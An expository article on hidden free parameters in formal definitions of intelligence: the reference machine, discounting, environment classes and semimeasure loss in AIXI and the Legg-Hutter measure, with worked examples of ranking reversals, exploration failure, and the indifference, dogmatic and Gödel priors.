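# Hidden free parameters in formal definitions of intelligence

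## What do formal definitions of intelligence leave open?

A formal definition of intelligence describes mathematically what makes an agent intelligent, precisely enough that two people who apply it to the same agent should get the same answer. The most studied definitions come from universal artificial intelligence, a theory that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter began to publish in 2000. The theory centers on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that learns to collect reward in any environment a computer program could describe. Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg then used the theory to define a measure of universal intelligence, which assigns every agent a number and AIXI the highest one. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the measure exactly, so researchers use both as ideals against which to compare real systems.

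The Legg-Hutter measure appeals largely because it seems to assume little. An IQ test depends on which puzzles its makers choose and how they weight them. The Legg-Hutter measure uses all computable environments instead and weights them by simplicity. But its formulas still contain symbols whose values someone has to choose before calculating a score. Here, a free parameter is a choice that the theory requires but does not determine.

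### Agents, environments and policies

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distil dozens of earlier definitions into the informal statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they divide the world into an agent and an environment that exchange symbols in cycles. In cycle t, the agent sends an action, aₜ, and the environment returns a percept, eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far.

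A policy, π, maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities for the possible next actions. The environment, μ, assigns a probability to each possible percept, given the history and the latest action. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any stretch of interaction. For two cycles it is

π(a₁) × μ(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁e₁) × μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

where the bar means "given".

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. The environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, because that is right half the time and the other guesses are each right a quarter of the time. The reward is the only part of the formalism that specifies the agent's goal.

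### Value

An agent receives rewards in cycles, and a policy that earns more early may earn less in total than one that earns more later. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) compares two agents. The first immediately finds a reward of 0.5 and collects it in every cycle. The second explores for 90 cycles, earning 0.1 per cycle on average, and then earns 1 per cycle. The first agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000.

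To say which did better, the theory weights reward by time. The value of policy π in environment μ is

V(π, μ) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …]

Here E is the expectation, the average over all histories that π and μ can produce together, and γₜ is the discount function, the weight given to reward in cycle t. The weights are never negative and have a finite sum, which keeps the value finite. A common choice is geometric discounting, γₜ = αᵗ, with α between 0 and 1. On Legg's calculation, the explorer has the higher value when α is above about 0.991, and the quick agent does when α is below that, although each agent behaves the same way in both cases. Legg therefore treats γ as a free parameter of AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) instead uses a horizon, so that reward counts in full up to some cycle m and not at all afterwards.

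Legg and Hutter want neither device in their measure, because they are after a single definition of intelligence, "not a range of definitions that vary according to a free parameter". So they drop γ and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, such as one that gives a reward of at most 2^(−t) in cycle t. Such an environment has a discount built into its rewards, so the choice of how to weigh rewards over time has moved from the formula for value to the set of permitted environments. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the rewards now have this preference about time "already factored in".

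### Program length and the universal prior

An agent that does not know its environment must first assign a probability to each possible environment. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed assigning higher probabilities to simpler environments and measuring simplicity by program length.

The proposal needs a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and simulate any other computer. The machine that a theorist picks for measuring program lengths is the reference machine, U. In effect it is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

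K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and U(p) is its output. Legg gives the example of a one-line program in the language C that prints the digit 1 for ever. A program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, so the string of ones is the simpler object. No algorithm can compute K in general, because a short program may run for ages before anyone learns what it prints.

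The length of the shortest program for an object depends on the reference machine, but only within a limit. If U′ is another universal machine, some program q makes U′ behave like U. Anything that U can produce from a program p, U′ can produce from q followed by p, so any object's complexity on U′ exceeds its complexity on U by at most ℓ(q) bits. This is the invariance theorem, and most defences of the theory's objectivity rely on it.

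Solomonoff's prior turns lengths into probabilities. The prior probability that a sequence begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over every program p whose output on U begins with x. This is the chance that U prints a string beginning with x when tosses of a fair coin supply its program. Each further bit of program halves the contribution.

Legg also describes a second construction, which agrees with the first up to a constant factor and is easier to extend to agents. It gives each hypothesis ν a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)) and uses the weights to average the hypotheses' predictions. It then adjusts the weights as data arrive, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Legg's example is a coin that may have two heads, two tails or one of each. With equal starting weights, four heads in a row leave a probability of 16/17 that the coin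 has two heads, and the averaged prediction for a fifth head is 33/34. If an observer had instead started with 98 per cent on the fair coin and 1 per cent on each trick coin, the same four tosses would leave the fair coin at about 86 per cent and the probability of a fifth head at about 57 per cent. The two predictions would converge over a longer run of heads, but until then they depend on the starting weights.

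### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

Hutter extended this from predicting to acting. Let ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) be the probability that environment ν produces certain percepts when the agent takes certain actions. The universal mixture is the weighted sum

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

over all environments ν in the chosen class, with K(ν) the length of the shortest program on U that identifies ν. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this mixture:

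AIXI = arg max V(π, ξ)

where "arg max" picks out the policy π that makes the expression largest. In each cycle AIXI reweights the environments in the light of the history so far. For every available action it then works out the expected reward to come, on the assumption that it will also choose best in all later cycles, and it takes the action with the highest figure.

The Legg-Hutter measure scores any policy over the same kind of weighted collection:

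Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ with total reward of at most 1, and Υ (upsilon) is the policy's intelligence. The two formulas are closely related, and a parameter that is free in one is also free in the other. Value is an average, so averaging over environments before adding up reward gives the same result as adding up reward first. V(π, ξ) therefore equals the weighted sum of the separate values V(π, ν). If both formulas use the same class of environments and treat time the same way, AIXI has the greatest possible Υ by construction.

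Legg and Hutter show how the measure ranks some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks above it. This ranking is plausible, but it depends on the small weight of chess, which depends on how long a program for chess is on U.

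### A ranking that reverses

Two environments and two policies are enough to show how much an intelligence score depends on the weights. The environment Alternate, adapted from an example by Legg and Hutter, gives a reward of 2^(−t) in cycle t if the agent's action differs from its previous one, and otherwise nothing. Repeat gives the same reward if the action is the same as the previous one. Rewards start in the second cycle, so the most an agent can collect in either environment is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The agent has two actions, up and down. The constant policy always plays up, and the switching policy alternates between up and down.

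Suppose the shortest program for Repeat on reference machine U is 3 bits long and the shortest for Alternate is 5 bits long. The weights are then 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−5) = 1/32. The constant policy scores 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 0 = 1/16, and the switching policy scores 1/8 × 0 + 1/32 × 1/2 = 1/64. On a second machine, U′, the two lengths are swapped.

| Policy | Value in Repeat | Value in Alternate | Υ on U | Υ on U′ |
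|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/2 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Switching | 0 | 1/2 | 1/64 | 1/16 |
| Random | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/128 | 5/128 |

The constant policy, which always plays up, is four times as intelligent as the switching policy on U and a quarter as intelligent on U′. A policy that tosses a coin for every action gets half the available reward in each environment and ranks between the other two on both machines. The choice of machine therefore determines whether the constant policy is more or less intelligent than acting at random.

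The invariance theorem holds throughout this example, and each complexity changed by only 2 bits. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a 2-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 4, which was enough here. A 1,000-bit interpreter, about 125 characters of code, could change a weight by a factor of up to 2^1000.

The full measure covers infinitely many environments, so a single pair of them is not enough to reverse a ranking. Legg and Hutter expect that switching between simple reference machines will make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, but they do not prove this. They also report that the order of their own simple examples was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Both claims depend on a prior judgement about which machines are simple or natural.

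### The free parameters

The weights are one of several things that the formulas take as given.

| Free parameter | What someone has to fix | Where it enters the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Reference machine, U | The language in which program lengths count | K, and through K every weight in ξ and Υ |
| Environment class | Which environments are candidates at all | The set over which the sums in ξ and Υ run |
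| Action and percept spaces | The symbols that agent and environment can send | The inputs and outputs of π and μ |
| Discount function, γ, or horizon, m | How much reward counts in each cycle | The factors γₜ in V, or the cycle at which the sum stops |
| Reward range | The lowest and highest possible reward | The values that rₜ can take in V |
| Reward source | What in the world generates the number | The part of μ that produces rₜ |
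| Reading of semimeasure loss | What happens when an environment's probabilities fall short of one | The expectation E in V |
| Tie-breaking | Which of several equally good policies or actions to take | The arg max that defines AIXI |

Hutter names several of these free parameters himself. He assumes finite sets of actions and percepts and a reward between 0 and some maximum, and he resolves ties by taking the candidate that comes first in alphabetical order. He expects the choice of symbols to introduce no bias if the spaces are simple enough, and suggests using all strings of length 2^16. Legg and Hutter defend their class of environments by arguing that a larger one would include environments that nobody could describe in finite terms, let alone use in a test. They also acknowledge that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents, and that a more accurate framework would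 contain a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They put that system inside the environment for convenience.

Semimeasure loss needs more explanation. Some programs produce a few percepts and then compute for ever without producing another, and no algorithm can weed all of them out. AIXI's class therefore includes defective environments, whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than one. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define it as

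L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xe)

where ν(x) is the probability that the interaction begins with x, and the sum runs over every percept e that could come next. (The agent's actions are left out of the notation here.) One can read the loss as the chance that the interaction ends, which the literature often describes as the agent's death. One can also read it as ignorance: the hypothesis has stopped making predictions, and the world may well go on.

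An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows that an agent's best action can depend on how we interpret semimeasure loss, the probability missing from a hypothesis's predictions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward comes. If the missing probability is the chance that the interaction ends, then with discount γₜ = 2^(−t), always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. Under the most common proposal for repairing such hypotheses, the missing probability is only a gap in the prediction, and the rest is rescaled to add up to one. The interaction then never ends, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2, so action 2 is better. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death.

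### Claims of objectivity

In his abstract, Hutter presents a "parameter-free theory of universal Artificial Intelligence" and calls AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In the body of the text, he notes that the model "(slightly) depends" on the choice of universal Turing machine, because program lengths are defined only up to an additive constant, and he calls the horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. He thus uses "parameter-free" to mean free of parameters apart from the horizon and some details he considers unimportant. The choice of machine is one of those details, but theorems that Hutter later helped to prove show that it can matter a great deal.

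Legg and Hutter's paper contains the same tension within a few paragraphs. Under the heading "Objective", they write that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". When they compare about a dozen tests and definitions of machine intelligence, they give theirs full marks for being unbiased, objective and fully defined. Yet they concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They had objected to a free parameter for the discount rate because it yields a range of definitions where they wanted one. By that standard, the choice of reference machine should have disqualified their formula as well.

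Legg gives a serious argument that the universal prior is better than an arbitrary one. The traditional way to express ignorance is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how one describes them. Let θ be the unknown chance that a coin lands heads. If every value of θ is equally likely, the probability that θ is below 1/4 is 1/4. If every value of the square root of θ is equally likely, the same event has probability 1/2. Weights of the form 2^(−K) largely avoid this problem because translating a hypothesis from one description to the other takes a short, fixed program, which changes its weight by at most a constant factor. In prediction, a small factor of that kind soon matters little as data accumulate. The argument supports an exponential penalty on program length, but it does not determine which machine to use for measuring that length, and a constant factor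 was enough to reverse the ranking of the constant and switching policies.

Recent authors repeat the claim but qualify it. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence", but their paper is about a choice that earlier accounts had mostly left implicit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, use the Legg-Hutter score as an informal yardstick for machines beyond human level. They write that Solomonoff's prior is "not an arbitrary choice" and follows from first principles. But they grant that when a task has no fixed end, there is no unique best trade-off between early and late reward, so someone has to choose a discounting scheme.

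Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often regard the choice of reference machine as irrelevant in the limit, since any universal machine can simulate any other by adding a fixed length to the program, but that the choice may matter in practice. Critics object that average performance over all computable environments is the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this world. Restricting the class of environments would meet this objection but require strong assumptions, and Genewein and colleagues describe changing the reference machine as a softer way to achieve the same end. That proposal makes sense only if the choice of machine affects how much weight each environment gets, and therefore which agents count as intelligent.

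## Why does the choice of machine matter more for acting than for predicting?

Theorists who treat the choice of reference machine as a detail are usually thinking of prediction, where two theorems support this view. The first limits how much changing the machine can alter program lengths, and the second uses that limit to bound prediction mistakes. AIXI also predicts, but its actions affect what it observes, and no equivalent of the second theorem applies to the reward it collects.

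### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem holds in both directions. If the translating program q makes U′ behave like U, and q′ makes U behave like U′, then for every object x,

K(x) on U′ ≤ K(x) on U + ℓ(q)

K(x) on U ≤ K(x) on U′ + ℓ(q′)

The theorem is useful because the same q works for every x. (The theory uses machines on which no program is the beginning of a longer one, so U′ can tell where q stops and the program for x starts.)

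Suppose that the two programs that translate between U and U′ are each 100 bits long. A string with a complexity of 1,000,000 bits on U then has a complexity between 999,900 and 1,000,100 bits on U′, a change of at most 0.01 per cent. A string with a complexity of 50 bits on U could have a complexity of 150 bits on U′, three times as much.

Prior odds can change much more. Suppose hypothesis A has a complexity of 300 bits on U and hypothesis B has 310, so the universal prior favours A by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. Under the theorem, A could need 400 bits on U′ and B only 210, which would favour B by 2^190 to 1. The odds would then have shifted by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60. A limited amount of evidence can still undo this shift, provided that evidence keeps arriving. If each observation is twice as probable under A as under B, Bayes' rule doubles the odds in favour of A each time, so 190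 observations make the odds even and another 10 restore the original 1,024 to 1.

### How many mistakes a bad machine costs

In sequence prediction it does keep arriving. Solomonoff's predictor guesses whichever symbol has the highest probability under the prior M, and then sees the true one. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, gives a short argument that bounds the mistakes when a program generates the sequence without any randomness. If the predictor guesses wrongly, it gave the wrong symbol at least as much probability as the right one, so the right one had at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability that M assigns to the true sequence so far. But that probability can never fall below 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program for the sequence x contributes that much to M by itself. Hence

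number of mistakes ≤ K(x)

A predictor using U makes at most 30 mistakes on a sequence that has a 30-bit program on U, however long the sequence runs. With a 100-bit translator, a predictor using U′ makes at most 130 mistakes on the same sequence.

Hutter gives a similar bound for random sequences. It limits the expected sum, over all time, of the squared differences between the predictor's probability for the next symbol and the true probability. This sum is at most about 0.35 × K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the complexity of the true source μ. If K(μ) is 100 bits larger on another machine, the limit rises by about 35. It is still finite, so the errors in the probabilities must shrink towards zero on any machine. Hutter concludes that, apart from the computation required, sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way".

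The bound is much less helpful for short sequences. A predictor limited to 130 mistakes could still get all of the first 130 symbols wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m mistakes in the first m guesses. Since a translator can be arbitrarily long, no guarantee for a fixed amount of data holds on every machine. The bound also doesn't specify when the mistakes will occur. Leike notes that the predictor's probability for the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

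### Untried actions

Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI inherits the optimality guarantees of Solomonoff induction. This is true of its predictions about the actions it actually takes. The proof that the universal mixture ξ converges to the true environment μ works for any sequence of actions, which Hutter calls "pure spectators" in the argument. Leike states the result in terms of value: if an agent follows policy π in environment μ, then

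V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0

with probability 1, where both values count only the reward still to come. This is on-path convergence, usually called on-policy convergence in the literature. The agent learns what its own policy is worth. Some other policy may be worth far more in μ, and the agent may underestimate it for ever because it never follows it.

A predictor cannot get stuck in this way, because the next symbol appears whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the percept that follows the action it took. Hutter illustrates the difference with a large set of actions, exactly one of which earns a reward. If there are 2^20 actions, about a million, specifying the right one takes roughly 20 bits. A predictor that saw the right answer after every guess would make at most about 20 mistakes, while an agent that learns only whether its latest action was right may need a million attempts. The best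 general bound on mistakes is therefore about 2^K for an agent, compared with K for a predictor. A 100-bit translator can multiply the agent's bound by 2^100, but would add only 100 to the predictor's.

That agent at least keeps trying. A second agent has two levers and considers only two environments, Rich and Poor. In every cycle, the left lever gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments, while the right lever gives 1 in Rich and 0 in Poor. The agent uses geometric discounting with α = 0.9, and we scale values so that a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1. Pulling the left lever forever is then worth 0.6. Trying the right lever is worth 1 in Rich. In Poor it is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, because the agent gets nothing for one cycle and then returns to the left lever. The program for Rich is longer than the program for Poor by 2 bits on machine U and by 3 bits on U′.

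| Machine | Prior odds, Rich to Poor | Probability of Rich | Value of trying the right lever | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 to 4 | 0.200 | 0.632 | Right |
| U′ | 1 to 8 | 0.111 | 0.591 | Left |

On U, the agent tries the right lever and learns which environment it is in. On U′, it pulls the left lever, which gives the same reward in both environments, so the odds it assigns to them never change and it never tries the right lever. Its predictions about the left lever are all correct, but if the environment is Rich, it forgoes 0.4 of reward in every cycle, forever. For a predictor, one extra bit of program length would have raised the limit on its mistakes by only one.

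Hutter recognised in 2003 that an agent may not act well even if its predictions converge for the actions it takes. To fix this, he proposed requiring the agent's errors about alternative actions to stay within a fixed multiple of its errors about the action it takes, but he conceded that some relevant environments violate this condition. Leike and Hutter later concluded that AIXI cannot have an invariance theorem, because an agent that explores too little can keep its prior's bias indefinitely. In the extreme case, a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI to a policy chosen in advance.

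### Heaven and hell

The agent with two levers could correct its belief by trying the other lever. An agent has no such opportunity in a pair of environments that Hutter calls HeavenHell, where there are two actions, 0 and 1, and only the first choice matters. In environment μ₀, starting with action 0 leads to heaven, a reward of 1 in every cycle, and starting with action 1 leads to hell, a reward of 0 in every cycle. In μ₁, the outcomes are swapped.

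An agent that knew its environment would earn m over m cycles. But a policy must choose its first action before it receives any percept, so it starts the same way in both environments and can't come close to earning m in each. A policy that starts with 0 earns m in μ₀ and nothing in μ₁. One that starts with 1 does the reverse, and one that tosses a coin has an expected reward of m/2 in each.

If these are the only candidates, AIXI picks the action that suits the environment with the larger weight. If the program for μ₀ is one bit shorter than the program for μ₁, μ₀ has twice the weight of μ₁ and AIXI takes action 0. On a machine where μ₁ has the shorter program, AIXI starts with action 1. The first reward then reveals which environment it is in, and it predicts every later reward correctly. It makes at most one prediction error, but its first action may have lost it all the reward it could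 ever have earned.

Hutter does not count this against AIXI, since no agent without prior knowledge of the environment could do better. He suggests a gentler test, in which each of AIXI's actions is compared with what a fully informed agent would do after the same history. AIXI passes if its share of wrong decisions tends to zero. A fatal first action then counts as only one wrong decision, because no later action could improve matters. Hutter claims that AIXI, given a growing horizon, would pass in every environment "of relevance", though he is not sure about "strange" ones. His defence answers the objection that some other agent would do better, but the choice of reference machine matters just as much as before, because the weights still determine in which of the two environments AIXI ends up in hell.

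### Why AIXI stops exploring

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails even weak tests of this kind. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of asymptotic optimality, both based on the gap between the best value still available after the current history and the value of the agent's own policy. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time tends to zero, which allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Lattimore and Hutter report that Orseau proved no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can meet that standard.

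In Leike's version of the proof, a safe action in the environment μ gives a reward of 1/2. An exploratory action leads into a corridor where every reward is 0 and eventually back to the start. If the agent enters in cycle t, the corridor is so long that at most a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight falls on cycles after it. The value of entering is therefore at most 1/t.

Suppose that AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. By on-path convergence, its estimate of its own future reward on entering would tend towards the true figure, and so towards zero. But μ is deterministic and no percept ever contradicts it, so the probability AIXI assigns to μ never falls below its starting weight w. The safe action is worth 1/2 in μ, so AIXI always expects at least w/2 from playing safe, and it would not enter the corridor when it expected less from entering. Therefore, after some cycle,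 AIXI never explores again.

Suppose a second environment is identical to μ up to that cycle but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for the exploratory action. AIXI receives the same percepts as before, so it keeps choosing the safe action. Its value is 1/2 below the best available in every later cycle. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The second environment depends on when AIXI stops exploring, which depends on the prior. Every reference machine therefore gives an AIXI that fails somewhere, and the choice of machine affects where it fails. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, attributes the failure to a bad universal prior. Orseau's result is stronger, since no universal prior avoids the failure.

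The proof assumes that the discount function is computable, because the environment must calculate how long to make the corridor. All the usual discount functions meet this condition. The proof also assumes that the class of environments includes ones that change after the agent has stopped exploring. Leike describes a narrower class in which a Bayesian agent does become strongly optimal. These environments have finitely many states, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and every policy eventually reaches every state. The guarantee also requires the effective horizon, the span that holds most of the discount weight, to grow without limit. Exploring such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of cycles, which become an ever smaller share of the growing horizon.

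In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau argues that AIXI's behaviour can be suboptimal and "still the most rational one". An agent that discounts the future has good reason to stop giving up reward for information it expects to be worthless. But that expectation comes from the prior, and in the two-lever example, one bit of program length can reverse it.

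### Agents that keep exploring

Agents that explore more than AIXI can meet a standard of asymptotic optimality whatever the reference machine. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reviews several. One, BayesExp, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, and is weakly optimal. Another, which uses Thompson sampling, draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best available value tends to zero. According to *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), a third agent, Inq, is strongly optimal if its horizon is bounded. The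 paper tentatively suggests that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal.

But the extra exploration is dangerous. The Thompson sampling paper notes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain something valuable. Once it is in a trap it cannot leave, all its actions are equally bad, so each counts as optimal. An agent that goes to hell in the first cycle of Hutter's example is optimal by this standard from the second cycle on. The guarantee holds on every reference machine partly because it ignores losses from traps, which are the losses that the choice of machine can cause.

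## How can a choice of machine make an agent dogmatic?

AIXI stops exploring too early in some environments, whichever reference machine it uses. Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of machine can also determine almost everything AIXI does. For any computable policy, they construct a universal machine on which AIXI follows that policy as long as the expected reward from doing so is more than negligible. These machines meet the theory's requirements, since they can run every program and give every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight.

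### The indifference prior

Their simplest construction concerns an agent with a finite lifetime, which counts rewards up to cycle m and none afterwards. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Starting from an ordinary machine U, Leike and Hutter define a machine U′ whose programs all begin with a string s of m extra bits. U′ uses s to scramble the agent's actions and passes the rest of the program, p, to U:

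U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s)

Here "xor" swaps the action only in the cycles where s has a 1. Each program on U therefore has 2^m versions on U′, one for each string s. These versions all have the same length, and so the same weight.

Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for action 0 in the first cycle and nothing for action 1. On U′, half of its versions reward action 0 and the other half reward action 1, so each action has an expected reward of 1/2. Every other environment is balanced in the same way, so the two actions tie. The first percept may reveal the first bit of s, but the second bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the actions tie again in the second cycle and in every later cycle up to m. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. If it takes the alphabetically first action, it will choose action 0 for its whole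 lifetime.

U′ is an odd machine because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to be designed for one particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m cycles, the theorem no longer applies.

### The dogmatic prior

The indifference prior leaves AIXI with no preference among policies. A dogmatic prior makes it prefer one policy that the designer of the machine has chosen. Let π be that policy, which must be computable, and let ξ be any universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define a punishing environment, ν, by two rules:

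- As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ.
- From the first action that π would not have taken, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.

Because π is computable, a program can check each action against it, so ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments. Leike and Hutter then pick a small number ε and define a new mixture:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This mixture includes ξ, so it gives every environment a positive weight and counts as universal. Its weights add up to less than one, which the theory allows. By the theorem, if the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing with π is above ε under ξ, then π's next action is the only optimal one for an AIXI that uses ξ′.

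The proof begins with what the agent can learn. While it follows π, every percept is equally probable under ν and ξ, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. However long the agent lives, the probability of ν stays at

½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

and the probability of ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε).

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so the value of continuing is its value under ξ, which is more than ε by assumption. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). This is less than ε, so AIXI follows π.

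With ε = 0.01, an obedient agent assigns a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, to the punishing environment for its whole life. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Suppose π is the policy of always pulling the left of two levers. In the true environment, the left lever gives a reward of 0.02 in every cycle and the right lever gives 1. Once ξ predicts the left lever's reward accurately, the agent values pulling left at 0.02 and deviating at no more than 0.0099, so it pulls left. It forgoes 98 per cent of the available reward, and nothing it observes counts against its prior, because its predictions about the left lever are correct.

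Leike and Hutter prove that the policy does not have to be computable if the agent has a finite lifetime. Such an agent can encounter only finitely many histories, so a program can store the policy's action for each of them in a table. They also show that, if the lifetime is infinite, AIXI can come as close as one likes to the value of any computable policy in every environment. They choose ε small enough to enforce the policy up to some cycle k, and discounting makes the later rewards negligible.

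### Why a short translator is no protection

One might expect such a machine to be very different from an ordinary one. By the usual measure, the length of a translating program, it need not be. Leike and Hutter calculate that running U's programs on the dogmatic machine U′ costs −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up. For ε = 0.01 that is 7 bits. (The factor of ½ in their mixture strictly adds an eighth. Leike later gave a version of the proof with weights of ε and 1 − ε, for which 7 bits is exact.)

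A predictor that switched to a machine with a 7-bit translator would make at most 7 more mistakes than its old limit. For AIXI, the short translator ensures only that the original mixture keeps about a hundredth of the total weight. Since no value exceeds 1, a hypothesis with that weight can add at most a hundredth to an action's value, and any policy worth more than that outweighs it. Seven observations, each twice as likely under ξ as under ν, would make up for the 7 bits, but AIXI could get such observations only by deviating from π.

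A longer translator allows a stronger dogma. The threat of punishment can enforce any policy worth more than 0.1 with a 4-bit translator, more than 0.001 with 10 bits, and more than 0.000001 with 20 bits.

A translator in the other direction, which lets U run the programs of U′, can be much longer because it has to contain descriptions of π and ε, as well as of U itself. A rule against long translators in this direction would exclude a dogma that takes a million bits to describe, but not a simple one such as "always take action 0". Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators in both directions, but object that this only moves the problem to the choice of U, the machine used as the standard of comparison.

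### The Gödel prior

Leike's thesis adds a machine that harms AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, even though the machine's translator has length zero. AIXItl considers programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own policy's value. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and admits a program only if it finds a proof that the program's estimate is never too high. In each cycle, it takes the action of the admitted program with the highest estimate.

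Leike's machine U′ works like U, except that in cycle k, before it runs a program, it spends k steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output a value of 2, which is too high because true values never exceed 1. If the axioms are consistent, it never finds one, so U′ always gives the same output as U. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that such axioms, if consistent, cannot prove their own consistency. A proof from these axioms that some program's value is never too high would prove that the search never succeeds, and so that the axioms are consistent. AIXItl only admits programs that have such a proof, so it admits none, however large its limits on length, time and proofs.

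U and U′ compute the same function, so complexities and prior weights are the same on both, and AIXI would behave identically. The damage comes from how the machine's definition is written. Stronger axioms could prove Peano arithmetic consistent and so get past this check, but Leike's construction also works with those axioms in place of Peano arithmetic. AIXItl therefore has a further free parameter, the formal system in which it looks for proofs. Leike recommends approximating AIXI directly with increasing computation, which requires no proofs.

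The table shows Leike's upper bounds on the translators' lengths for all three machines. K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and K(PA) is the complexity of Peano arithmetic.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
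| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) + a constant | 0 |

### What happens to the intelligence measure

AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score only if the score and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter examine the case where the machines differ. Their version of the measure has an explicit discount function and includes environments with semimeasure loss. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, but no policy scores exactly 0 or 1 because the class includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0.

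Suppose we score agents' intelligence using the universal machine U. The policy that minimises expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister", gets the lowest score. No computer can run this policy, but a computable policy can store its actions for the first k cycles in a table and, if k is large enough, score within 0.005 of it. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI will imitate the computable policy closely enough to score within 0.005 of that policy. This AIXI therefore scores within 0.01 of the minimum on U, although it is the most intelligent agent possible when scored using the machine that defines its own prior.

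Another option is to keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Let a be the action that AIXI takes first. Leike and Hutter define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is a, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight and the original mixture has 1 per cent, AIXI scores at most 0.01. Every policy that always starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards.

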